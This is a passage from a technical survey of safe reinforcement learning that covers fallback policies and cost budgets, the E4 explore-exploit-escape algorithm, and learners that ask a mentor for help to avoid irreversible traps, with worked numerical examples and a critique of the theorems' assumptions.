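A designer who relies on similarity needs some reason to believe that L is high enough. Measurements from the safe set cannot prove this, because two landscapes may be identical throughout the safe set and differ only in whether there is a cliff just outside it. This is the same problem as with M1 and M2. Measurements can prove that a proposed L is too low if they include a single pair of states with a steeper change than L allows.

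Yang and colleagues suggest estimating L from existing data. The designer repeatedly draws a sample of pairs, records the steepest change in each sample, and fits a statistical distribution to these maxima to estimate the highest possible rate of change. This is reasonable if the data cover the whole environment. If they come only from places that were already safe, they may leave out the steep changes that matter, but someone would have had to take a risk to collect data from anywhere else.

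They also suggest starting with a high value of L and gradually lowering it until the algorithm gives a useful result, without going below the true value. But the designer doesn't know the true value. The safe set tends to grow as the assumed L falls, even when L is already too low, so the designer can't use its size to decide when to stop. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the settings of their Gaussian process to achieve both safety and good exploration. A bad setting does no harm in a simulation, but a designer with a real rover could not tune the settings by trial and error.

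Physical knowledge can sometimes provide a bound without any trials. For example, a one-kilowatt heater can warm 100 kilograms of water by at most about 0.14 degrees per minute. If the water is at 60 degrees and must stay below 70, the learner has more than an hour before it can reach the limit, whatever it does with the heater. This holds only if nothing else heats the water, such as a chemical reaction. With two unmarked valves, no similar law lets the learner infer the contents of one from the contents of the other.

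Measurements from a distance can also help. The Mars maps in these experiments came from an orbiting spacecraft, which could survey craters safely. But the map that Turchetta and colleagues used had a resolution of one metre, so it could not show narrower cracks.

Finally, the learner can check the assumption as it moves. Suppose L is 0.1, the value at the start is 0.5, and the true value falls by 0.2 per unit. A learner that measures after one unit finds 0.3, although the assumption implies at least 0.4. It can stop there, before the value reaches 0. A learner that measures only when it reaches a target 5 units away will already have passed through unsafe states. Frequent measurements give a warning if the value declines gradually, but not if it stays at 0.5 for four units and then drops at the edge of a cliff.

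## Having one action or policy known to be safe

An action or policy that the designer knows in advance to be safe is a fallback. For example, a learner that may be near the edge of a cliff can stay where it is, as long as staying there is safe. If the fallback is safe in every situation, the learner can stay safe by using it forever. But a learner that only waits earns nothing in M1 or M2, so the harder question is how much it can learn about its other actions while staying safe. This depends mainly on how much harm a bad action can do in a single try.

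### Exploring within a budget

Suppose the learner has a budget of 0.5 for its expected cost in each round. The fallback costs 0.2, and no action costs more than 1. If the learner explores with probability p and otherwise uses the fallback, its expected cost is at most

(1 − p)·0.2 + p·1.

This stays within the budget if p is at most (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.375. The learner can therefore try something new in more than a third of rounds, starting with the first, even if everything it tries is as bad as possible.

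In general, the limit on p is the budget minus the fallback's cost, divided by the worst possible cost minus the fallback's cost. The numerator is the fallback's slack, often called Slater's gap. The table shows how the limit changes when the budget stays at 0.5.

| Cost of the fallback | Worst possible cost | Highest probability of exploring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 37.5% |
| 0.49 | 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
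| 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | unlimited | 0 |

A fallback leaves no room for exploration if it uses up the whole budget, or if the possible harm has no limit, even when the fallback itself stays well under the budget.

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula for the first episode of its algorithm, S-OPS. In later episodes, S-OPS chooses a promising policy by assuming that costs are as low as the data allow. It then calculates the highest cost this policy could have, and runs the fallback instead with just enough probability to stay within the budget at that cost. For example, if the data show that the new policy costs at most 0.6, the learner can use it with probability 0.3/0.4 = 75%. Once this upper estimate falls to 0.5, the learner no longer needs the fallback.

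S-OPS stays within the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − 5δ, and its regret grows in proportion to √T over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Both guarantees hold even if the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, but the costs must come from a fixed distribution. The regret bound contains a factor of 1/slack² when the slack is below 1, so reducing the slack from 0.3 to 0.1 makes this factor nine times as large.

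Some penalty for small slack is unavoidable. Stradi and colleagues construct two problems, each with one state and one constraint. Any algorithm whose total constraint violation grows more slowly than √T in the first has regret of at least order √T/slack in the second.

An earlier algorithm, from *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), avoids the explicit coin toss. The learner runs only the fallback until a cautious estimate of the fallback's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. It then considers every policy whose cautiously estimated cost is within the budget, and runs the one that might earn the most. Because the fallback has slack, these policies include some that mostly follow it but occasionally take an untried action. With high probability the learner never exceeds the budget.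 The main term of the regret bound grows with 1/slack rather than 1/slack², but here the rewards must also come from fixed distributions.

### Knowing that a safe policy exists

These guarantees require the learner to know a particular safe policy. As with M1 and M2, the existence of one is not enough. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore assumes both that a policy with slack exists and that the learner knows it.

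If costs are bounded, the learner can find a safe policy by making mistakes. Stradi and colleagues give an algorithm that spends a limited number of episodes searching for a policy with slack, then uses it as the fallback for S-OPS. The bound on total overspending doesn't grow with the length of the run, but it does grow with 1/slack⁴, so halving the slack multiplies it by 16. If the learner knows only that some policy stays within the budget, perhaps with no slack at all, they guarantee only that overspending grows no faster than in proportion to √T.

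Liu and colleagues also bound how far the learner exceeds the budget in total when it doesn't know a safe policy, but they let episodes under the budget offset episodes over it. Stradi and colleagues object to this because avoiding a collision today does not repair yesterday's crash. Their measure adds up only the amounts by which episodes exceed the budget.

The same pattern appears in problems without states. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (2025) studies a learner that chooses a point in each round and must satisfy a constraint. If the learner starts out knowing a point that satisfies the constraint with slack, it can satisfy the constraint in every round and have regret of order √T over T rounds. If it doesn't know such a point, the guarantee that it satisfies the constraint begins only after a number of rounds proportional to log T, which is no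 use if the first violation is fatal.

### Why budgets fail for catastrophes

If the worst possible cost is 1,000, the learner in the first example can explore in about one round in 3,300. This keeps the expected cost at 0.5, but a round in which it explores may cost 1,000. If that cost represents the learner's destruction and every untried action is fatal, the learner has about a 37% chance of surviving 3,300 rounds. It would still meet its budget in every round, because the budget limits only the expected cost.

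Saving up reward in advance doesn't solve the problem either. In a conservative bandit, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the learner's total reward must not fall below a fixed percentage of what a baseline policy would have earned. Suppose the baseline earns 1 per round and the requirement is 90%. After nine rounds of the baseline, the learner can take one round with no reward, since its total of 9 is exactly 90% of 10. By the same calculation, it could lose 1,000 after about 10,000 rounds. This rule makes sense for money, but a learner in a trap can't use past reward to get out.

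An error about the fallback also breaks the guarantee. Suppose the fallback costs 0.4, but the designer believes it costs 0.2. The learner explores with probability 0.375, so its expected cost may reach 0.625·0.4 + 0.375·1 = 0.625. This exceeds the budget of 0.5, even though the fallback is within it.

Choosing actions by coin toss doesn't help if every action has to be safe. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, study this stricter requirement and note that learning is impossible without an initial set of safe actions. Their learner keeps a list of constraint functions that still fit its observations and takes only actions that satisfy all of them. With high probability, all of these actions are safe.

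Whether such a learner makes progress depends on what it can learn from its safe actions. Suppose a heater raises the pressure in a tank by f times its power setting. The pressure must not exceed 1, and the designer knows only that f is between 0 and 10. Zero power is safe, and so is a setting of 0.1, because 10·0.1 = 1. If the learner tries 0.1 and measures a pressure of 0.2, it knows that f is 2 and can use any setting up to 0.5.

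If the dial is replaced with a switch, so that the power can only be 0 or 1, the learner can wait forever at zero power without finding out whether switching on is safe, because the pressure there is 0 whatever f is. Sridharan and Yoo give an algorithm with regret of order √T for linear constraints, which resemble the dial. They also prove a general lower bound, which implies that no safe algorithm can make its regret per round shrink to zero if the conflict between earning reward and learning about the constraint stays large on average.

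### Learning when to abstain

Liaw and Plaut replace the limit on harm with a limit on how quickly harm can increase. In their abstain-or-commit model, the reward changes with distance at a rate of at most L, so a single commitment near the familiar input can do only limited damage. Their algorithm also relies on inputs being drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

The algorithm first draws a trusted region around the familiar input, with a radius of ln T for a run of T rounds. It always abstains outside this region. Inside, it divides the inputs into cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)), where n is the number of numerical features in each input. For a million rounds and one feature, the radius is about 13.8 and the cubes are roughly 2,800 intervals of length 0.01. With L = 1, a single commitment in this region can lose at most about 14, which is small compared with a million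 rounds.

Within each cube, the learner commits until the evidence shows that committing is harmful. It keeps an average of the observed rewards and abstains permanently once

average + confidence margin + L·√n·(side length) < 0.

The confidence margin allows for noise and shrinks as the learner collects data. The last term allows for differences between inputs in the same cube. For example, if the average is −2, the confidence margin is 1.5 and the last term is 0.01, the sum is −0.49, so the learner stops committing in that cube. Abstaining gives no information about committing, so the learner never revises this decision.

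The algorithm is therefore cautious about unfamiliar inputs but quite bold about familiar ones. It tries every cube it meets in the trusted region, including harmful ones. If a cube is very harmful, a few tries reveal this. If it is only slightly harmful, the learner may keep committing, but each mistake costs little. Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·P(ln T),

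where σ² measures the noise and P(ln T) is the probability that an input lies at least ln T from the familiar one. For any fixed distribution of inputs, this grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round tends to zero.

The second term accounts for abstaining outside the trusted region. If inputs follow a bell curve, this term quickly becomes negligible. But if the probability that an input lies more than r away is 1/r, about 7% of inputs fall outside the region in a run of a million rounds, and 3.6% still do in a run of a trillion. If every input lies at distance T, the second term equals T, in line with the lower bound for such inputs.

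The first term can also be very large. Always abstaining has regret of at most T, because committing never earns more than 1 per round. With L + σ² and the hidden constant set to 1, the first term falls below T only after about 24 million rounds with one feature, and about 10³⁹⁰ rounds with ten. The bound may be pessimistic, but for most practical problems it does not show that the algorithm does better than always abstaining. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge the problem with many features, which also affects ordinary learning under this kind of similarity assumption.

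The algorithm must also be given L and σ². If it is given L = 1 but the true value is 100, the learner could lose almost 1,400 without warning by committing near the edge of the trusted region. Liaw and Plaut suggest that future algorithms might estimate these values, but estimating L from familiar inputs has the same weakness as estimating it from a safe set.

### What bandits leave out

This model is a bandit, meaning that it has no changing state. The learner's actions don't affect later inputs, so a bad decision can't make those inputs more dangerous, and the learner can always be safe in the next round by abstaining.

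In an MDP, a fallback that is safe in one state can be unsafe in another, and an action that does no immediate harm can lead from the first state to the second. For example, a boat's fallback might be to switch off its engine. This is safe in the harbour, and leaving the harbour does no immediate damage, but half an hour later the boat is among rocks, where switching off the engine would wreck it. A bandit algorithm that judged each action by its immediate result would treat leaving as harmless. A learner in an MDP needs a fallback that works wherever its actions might take it, or a way back to a place where one works.

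### Explore, exploit or escape

E4 (Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape) is an algorithm that plans a way back for a learner that cannot restart after a failure. It works in a constrained MDP with discounted costs. A state is "known" once the learner has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results accurately.

The learner has three main policies:

- The exploitation policy earns as much reward as possible in the known states.
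- The exploration policy tries to reach an unknown state.
- The escape policy returns from the unknown states to the known ones.

If the best policy for the whole environment earns much more than the best policy for the known states, it must visit unknown states. An exploration policy then has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state soon. If the difference is small, the exploitation policy is already good enough.

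In an unknown state, the learner takes whichever action it has tried least often there. Before each step, it checks whether it could still get back within its budget if every step in unknown states had the maximum cost and actions had the worst results that the designer considers plausible. For example, ignoring the discount on later costs, suppose the maximum cost is 1 per step, the budget for the trip is 20, and the way back takes at most three steps. The learner can then explore for up to 17 steps before it has to turn back. After returning, it follows a low-cost fallback for a while, such as staying in place, so that repeated trips do not exceed the long-run budget.

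With probability at least 1 − δ, E4 finds a policy within ε of the best policy that respects the budget. The number of steps it needs is polynomial in the number of states, the length of the planning horizon, 1/ε and a few other quantities. But for a grid of 100 cells with five actions, the general formula requires about 10³² visits to a cell before it counts as known, assuming costs and rewards of at most 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99, ε = 1 and 95% confidence. Better estimates of the range and variance of rewards and costs could reduce this number, and the learner may not need to know every cell.

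E4 also keeps the expected cost within the budget throughout learning, with probability at least

1 − (U·A·η + δ).

Here U is the number of unknown states, A is the number of actions, and η is the highest probability, for any one state and action, that the designer's list of plausible transition probabilities omits the true ones. If 91 of the 100 cells are unknown, U·A is 455. Even with η = 0.1%, the guarantee allows a failure probability of more than 45%. For this term to contribute only 1%, η must be about 0.002%.

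The learner has no data about unknown states at the start, so the designer must supply the list of plausible cases. One illustration of E4 uses a walled grid in which the learner initially knows nine cells along one wall. An expert knows that opposite walls are at least five steps apart and that moves fail at most 10% of the time, although the true rate is 5%. These bounds are enough for the learner to plan short trips. But if the grid contained a pit the expert had not considered, planning for the worst plausible case would not protect the learner.

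The most important assumption is that escape is always possible. Even if every step incurs the maximum cost, the learner must be able to return from every unknown state before using up its budget, with at least one step to spare for exploration. The environment must therefore be communicating and have a small diameter. M1 does not qualify because its trap has no exit. E4 can handle high-cost regions, but works only if none of them is a trap.

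Like other limits on expected cost, E4's budget allows individual runs to cost much more than the average. If the budget is large enough, a designer can lower it by three standard deviations of a run's cost. The probability that a run exceeds the original budget is then at most 10% by Cantelli's inequality, or about 0.1% if costs are normally distributed. Even 0.1% may be too high if exceeding the budget once would be catastrophic.

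### When doing nothing is dangerous

A fallback has to be safe in the situations where the learner uses it. Stradi and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that a safe policy is known, because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. This is plausible for a program that bids in advertising auctions, since a program that doesn't bid cannot overspend. It is wrong for a car on a motorway, where stopping in a traffic lane may be more dangerous than driving on, and for an aeroplane, which cannot stop in the air.

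The same objection applies to abstaining, which Liaw and Plaut give a reward of 0 for every input. A program that decides whether to pass on emergency calls might abstain by leaving a call unanswered. For an unfamiliar call, both deciding and abstaining might then be disastrous. Asking someone for help could be a better fallback, but only if the answer arrives in time.

Designers can often replace inaction with a short manoeuvre, such as a car changing lanes, pulling onto the hard shoulder and stopping. But if the manoeuvre takes ten steps, each with a 0.1% risk of an accident, using it once carries a risk of about 1%. A cautious learner that pulls over 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one accident, compared with about 10% for a learner that does so ten times. The more often a learner is in doubt, the more its safety depends on the fallback, so it should compare the fallback's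 risk with that of carrying on.

A fallback may also be safe in only some states. Stopping is safe in a car park, so the critical decision is whether to leave. Before leaving, the learner needs to know that it can reach another safe stopping place in every environment it still considers possible. Any other common safe action must meet the same condition, and knowing one safe action in the car park is not enough to meet it on the road.

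Other fallbacks work only for a limited time. A drone with 20 minutes of battery life can hover while it gathers information, but if landing takes five minutes, it has to start landing within 15. If the learner treats hovering as always safe, the drone will eventually run out of power and crash. The designer can account for this by including the remaining battery life in the state, so that hovering counts as safe only while enough power remains to land.

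Records of past use can be evidence that a fallback is safe, but only for the conditions they cover. A designer would learn almost nothing about stopping on a motorway from thousands of safe stops in car parks.

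## Asking a mentor for help

A learner that has no safe fallback for its situation may still be able to ask a mentor for help. A mentor who knows the environment recommends action a in M1 and action b in M2. The learner then knows which action is fatal, which it could otherwise find out only by taking one of the two.

If the learner asks at every step, the mentor makes every decision. Researchers therefore want both the regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. A learner that asks √T questions, for example, asks at 1% of steps in a run of 10,000 and at 0.1% in a run of a million.

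Learning safely from a mentor is easy when there are few states and the mentor always gives the same answer in the same state. The learner asks on its first visit to each state and repeats the answer on later visits. With 500 states, it asks at most 500 questions and always does what the mentor would have done. But as Plaut and colleagues point out, a learner in the real world will probably never be in exactly the same state twice, so this learner would never stop asking. To ask less often, it has to apply old answers to new states, and any of these guesses may be fatal.

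### When a mentor is not enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that even a perfectly safe mentor may not be enough. In its model, the learner receives an input in each round and chooses an action, which determines the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The learner never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

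Regret here is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret tends to 1 as T grows. In the worst case, the mentor would certainly survive and the learner almost certainly would not.

In the proof, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, an interval divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is slightly dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges, so the danger never changes abruptly. The safe action can differ from section to section, and the mentor's answer about one section gives no information about the others.

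Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the danger changes at a rate of 1 per unit of distance. A wrong action then has a risk of at most 0.005%, and 0.0025% on average. A learner that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If a coin toss decided which action is safe in each section, the learner guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each mistake carries little risk, but together they reduce its chance of survival to about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

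The proof requires the number of sections to be between the number of questions and T. With only 1,000 sections, the learner could ask about every one. With a million, each mistake would carry so little risk that the learner could guess wrong in every round and still survive with a probability of about 78%.

### What the learner needs to assume

The mentor's policy in this example has 10,000 unrelated parts, too many for the learner to ask about. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (final version 2026), Plaut and colleagues rule out such policies and obtain a guarantee for MDPs with traps. They make assumptions about the mentor, the similarity between states and the class of policies the mentor might follow.

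The mentor follows a fixed policy. When the learner asks for help, the mentor shows the action it would take in the current state before the learner has to act. The mentor does not have to be optimal, so regret here compares the learner's reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state.

The similarity assumption concerns the mentor's advice. Suppose the learner is in state s and copies the action that the mentor recommended in another state, s′. Compared with the mentor's action for s, this may change the probabilities of the next state by at most

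L·(distance between s and s′)

in total variation. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot. The algorithm doesn't use L, so the designer doesn't have to know it, unlike in the methods that expand a safe set. A larger L only weakens the guarantee.

The learner also knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and this class must not be too complex. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of states for which the class contains a policy for every combination of answers. For example, the rule "brake above a certain speed", with an unknown threshold, has a VC dimension of 1, because the mentor might say either "brake" or "don't brake" at any one speed, but no threshold requires braking at 50 and not at 60. In the example with sections, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit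 as T grows.

A finite VC dimension is enough only if the next state is sufficiently random. Whatever the learner does, no set of states may be more than 1/σ times as likely to come next as it is under some fixed reference distribution. This is a strong condition because a deterministic environment that visits N different states can satisfy it only if 1/σ is at least N, and the bounds on regret and the number of questions both grow with 1/σ.

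Without this randomness, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the states can force on the best possible predictor. Even the braking rule has an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the opponent can always choose a speed in the middle of the range where the threshold might still be, declare the prediction wrong and continue with the remaining half.

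The similarity assumption is also necessary. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues proved that without it a learner can fail even if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are sufficiently random. For example, suppose there are a million numbered locks, and the wrong key sets off an explosion. All but one take the left key, and only the mentor knows which one takes the right key. This rule is very simple, but learning that one lock takes the left key doesn't tell the learner whether the next one does. The learner has to open a random lock at each of a million steps, so it has about a 63% chance of meeting the exception at least once. If it asks about at most 10,000 locks, and any lock is equally likely to be the exception, there is at most a 1% chance that it has asked about the exception. It therefore has at least a 62% chance of setting off an explosion.

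### Three reductions

The proof of the 2026 theorem starts with an easy prediction problem and adds difficulties in three steps, which Plaut and colleagues call reductions. In the easy problem, the learner predicts the mentor's action at each step and then sees the correct answer. If the class has Littlestone dimension d, some predictor makes at most d mistakes, however long the run.

In the first reduction, instead of seeing every answer, the learner asks the mentor at each step with probability k/T, or about k times in all, and learns only from those steps. It doesn't notice its mistakes at other steps, so the bound on the expected number of mistakes rises from d to d·T/k.

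The second reduction keeps the extra risk from these mistakes small. Before it acts, the learner looks for a state within a distance ε where it previously asked for help and the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. If there is none, it asks and follows the answer, even if the state itself is familiar. If there is one, it acts without asking, and the similarity assumption limits the extra risk from a mistake to L·ε.

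The third reduction turns this safety guarantee into one about reward. Each mistake changes the probabilities of the next state by at most L·ε compared with the mentor's action. At any later step, the learner's distribution over states therefore differs from the mentor's by at most R, the total extra risk. With rewards between 0 and 1, the learner's expected reward is at most R lower than the mentor's per step, or T·R lower over the whole run. This bound includes losses from traps, since a trap can reduce total reward by at most T and the learner's chance of being in one exceeds the mentor's by at most R.

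The table below gives these bounds for states described by a single number, with L = 1, d = 5 and the paper's values of k and ε.

| Steps | Random questions | Expected mistakes, at most | Extra risk per mistake, at most | Total extra risk, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 31,623 | 158 | 0.1% | 15.8% |
| 10¹² | 10⁹ | 5,000 | 0.0001% | 0.5% |

The number of mistakes grows with the length of the run, but the risk per mistake falls faster. The learner has to know the length in advance to choose k and ε, unless it uses a standard technique of restarting with ever longer runs.

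### How many questions?

For states described by n numbers, the main theorem bounds the expected regret by a quantity of the order of

L·T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d·log T + 1/σ)

and the expected number of questions by one of the order of

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d + 1/σ + Dⁿ),

where d is the VC or Littlestone dimension and D is the greatest distance between any two states that the learner visits. (The terms with 1/σ disappear in the Littlestone case, and Dⁿ stands for its expected value.) The exponent is below 1, so both the regret per step and the share of steps with questions tend to zero. This holds for MDPs with traps and infinitely many states, without any resets, and answers a question that the 2024 paper had left open.

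The exponent is the same as in an earlier result for infinite state spaces without traps, but it is very close to 1 when n is large. The next table gives the value of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) without the other factors.

| Numbers describing a state | Questions in 10,000 steps | Questions in 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 (10%) | 31,623 (3%) |
| 2 | 2,154 (22%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| 5 | 4,642 (46%) | 316,228 (32%) |
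| 10 | 6,579 (66%) | 533,670 (53%) |
| 100 | 9,554 (96%) | 933,893 (93%) |

The other factors make the bound much weaker. If together they equal 10, the bound falls below one question per step only after 10^(2n+2) steps, which is 10,000 for n = 1 and 10²² for n = 10. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so for a robot that sees through a camera, the theorem shows only that the share of steps on which it asks a question eventually falls.

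Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" in such cases and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The learner has to ask questions across the whole state space because it has no other source of information. The researchers expect that starting with existing examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

### Learners that can outperform the mentor

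In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the learner relies on its list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor instead of a measure of distance. Suppose one hypothesis is M1 with an advisor who takes a, and the other is M2 with an advisor who takes b. There is no action that the advisor might take under both hypotheses, so the learner delegates the first step. If the advisor takes a, the learner can rule out the second hypothesis and needs no more help.

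Besides avoiding traps, the advisor must take one of the best long-term actions with probability above some ε in every state. Under this assumption, the learner can do better than the advisor. For example, if ten actions are all safe and the advisor picks among them at random, a learner that always delegated would earn only the average reward, while Kosoy's learner comes close to the reward of the best action.

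The guarantee uses discounted rewards, so the relevant length of time is the planning horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ). The average regret falls in proportion to H^(−1/4), and the number of delegations grows in proportion to H^(1/4). Increasing H from 10,000 to a million multiplies the delegations by only about three. But the bounds grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, two actions, ε = 10% and a hidden constant of 1, the regret bound is too loose to rule out any level of regret until H exceeds about 5·10¹³, even if recoverable mistakes lose no reward.

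Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, propose a learner called Mentee for the much larger class of all computable environments. Kosoy's method needs a finite list of MDPs with finitely many states, but its hypotheses also predict what the advisor would do in new states. This makes it more flexible than Cohen, Catt and Hutter assume. They set it aside because they take it to require that the learner has already seen the mentor take the same action in the same state.

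Mentee starts with a prior over environments and over the mentor's possible policies, which must include the true ones. It usually takes the actions with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. At other times it lets the mentor act, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from doing so. The prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so this probability tends to zero. In the long run, Mentee's expected future reward is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position, as long as the discounting doesn't make Mentee ever more farsighted.

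The words "from the same position" matter here, as they do for asymptotic optimality. Suppose Mentee gives M1 a prior probability of 99%, but the true environment is M2. Mentee's probability of deferring is always below 1, so it may act alone at the first step, in which case it takes a and falls into the trap. The theorem still holds, because the mentor could do no better from inside the trap. Cohen and colleagues state that Mentee's exploration is safe but that Mentee as a whole has no guarantee of safety.

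Mentee was tested in the same kind of grid with traps in which the asymptotically optimal learners had explored until they fell in. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to it at about 7% of steps and, on average over 20 runs, earned more reward than the mentor and the three other learners. A mentor that moves at random is easy to beat, but the result shows that a mentor that knows what to avoid can be useful even if it doesn't know how to do the task.

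| Learner | What the mentor must do | What the learner starts with | Reward promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks in unfamiliar states | Follow a fixed policy from a known class | The class and a way to measure distance | Close to the mentor's over the whole run |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Avoid traps and sometimes act optimally, in every state | A finite list of hypotheses | Close to the optimum over the whole run |
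| Mentee | Explore safely, with a policy that the prior includes | A prior over environments and mentor policies | Eventually at least the mentor's, from Mentee's current position |

### Mentors who err or answer late

In M1 and M2, a single answer from a mentor who is right 90% of the time is no more useful than the 90% lamp, so the risk in the worse environment is still at least 10%.

The theorem of Plaut and colleagues holds even if the mentor's policy is dangerous, but the learner can then be dangerous too. If the mentor has a 5% chance of disaster over a run of a million steps, the learner in the earlier example may have a chance of almost 21%. The theorem does not cover a mentor who sometimes answers wrongly by accident, because such a mentor follows no fixed policy. In the same example, a wrong answer about one unfamiliar state makes the wrong action look familiar at every state within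 0.001 of it. If the states are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, the learner will be in that neighbourhood about 2,000 times.

A mistake by Kosoy's advisor can also mislead the learner. Suppose an action is fatal 10% of the time, and the advisor accidentally takes it once and survives. Under every hypothesis, the advisor avoids such actions, so the learner discards the hypotheses in which this one is dangerous. If the learner then takes the action 20 times, it has an 88% chance of disaster. A participant in the forum discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* describes a later version of the method that allows for a small probability of such mistakes. The advisor must also avoid "corrupt" states, in which the advice or the reward signal is no longer reliable.

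The post that started this discussion argues that no physical learner can be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1, because cosmic rays could flip any sequence of bits in a computer's memory. This is hardly a practical worry, but it is a reason to accept a small failure probability instead of requiring zero.

Late answers cause a different problem. In the models of Kosoy and of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor responds within the same step, before anything else happens. But a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres while its passenger takes five seconds to answer. Even with a mentor, the car needs a fallback that is safe for those five seconds. The learner could instead ask in advance about situations it may soon meet. But if each step has three possible outcomes, the next five steps have 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences of outcomes, and the mentor might have to consider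 them all.

### Situations that only look familiar

A learner that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations has to recognise them. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can perfectly measure the distance to earlier states, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. No such detector exists. For example, the cautious image classifier described earlier had trained only on digits, but it asked for help with at most 89% of pictures of clothing.

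Small error rates can be disastrous when mistakes are fatal. Suppose a learner meets 1,000 new situations, fails to recognize 1% of them as new, and guesses right half the time in those cases. If the errors are independent, its chance of survival is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. To have a 99% chance of survival, it could overlook only about 0.002% of new situations.

The measure of distance may be wrong. If the risk of cancer jumped for spots larger than 3 mm, advice about a 3 mm spot could be badly wrong for a 3.1 mm one. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the state would place these two spots far apart. That is true, but building such a description requires knowing about the jump, and a learner that knew about it would have less need to ask.

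Two different situations can also look identical to the learner. After asking about one chemical tank, it may encounter another that looks the same but has its valves swapped. The distance between the two is zero, so the learner doesn't ask and opens the wrong valve. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the learner observes the complete state, including anything that distinguishes the tanks.

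### Dangers that the mentor does not recognise

A mentor may avoid a danger without knowing about it. A technician who always follows the usual procedure never mixes two particular chemicals, but may not know that they explode. If the learner asks what the technician would do, it gets a safe answer, but if it asks permission to mix them, the technician may agree. Cohen and colleagues therefore prefer a mentor who chooses actions to one who only vetoes them, at least in complex environments. They accept that a veto is better when the mentor can reliably recognise risky actions, because it interferes less with a learner that is already doing well.

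The mentor's habits protect the learner only in situations that the mentor normally gets into. In the theorem of Plaut and colleagues, the learner rarely leaves the states where the mentor would probably be, but the theorem doesn't guarantee more reward than the mentor gets. Mentee and Kosoy's learner can do better, but their plans may take them into states that the mentor has never seen. Kosoy's theorem covers these states only by assuming that the mentor would act safely there too.

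### Can enough be learned before a trap is met?

Human mentors learned what they know in the same world, mostly without a mentor of their own, which raises the question of whether real environments usually reveal their traps in time. The discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* includes a suggestion to assume that, catastrophes aside, following the advisor never leads so far off the best course that returning would take too long. One objection is that returning is usually impossible in the real world. A reply defends the assumption as an approximation, because most superficially reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences.

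The optimistic view can be understood as exploration in layers. A weak learner explores first, and its mistakes are rarely fatal because it cannot do much. A more powerful learner then starts with everything the first one learned, and so on. Evolution, human culture and individual people might be three such layers. If each of five layers carried an independent risk of 1%, the total risk would be about 4.9%.

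Some features of the physical world support this view. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, and most effects are local and fade with time. Small systems also often behave like large ones, so a chemist can test a reaction in a flask before running it in a tank. Optimists also point out that early experimenters with electricity and chemicals could not have known that their work was harmless on a large scale, yet it turned out well.

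Sceptics reply that most species have died out, and that people could not have observed a world in which an early experiment had killed everyone. They also doubt that trial and error could teach anyone to prevent a nuclear war. Optimists agree that nobody should start a war to test a theory about it, but they think this illustrates their point, because people already know enough to avoid the experiment.

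The two sides differ mainly over how often earlier knowledge carries over to new dangers. A learner can infer a great deal about nuclear weapons from physics and history, but nothing about the two unmarked valves, however much of the plant it has explored.

The claim that an agent can always learn enough before it meets a trap may also be circular, because it may only restate the assumption that safe learning is possible. The claim has more content if someone specifies the earlier learner independently, for example by limiting its computing power, and then shows that what this learner can safely discover is enough to identify the traps in the next layer.
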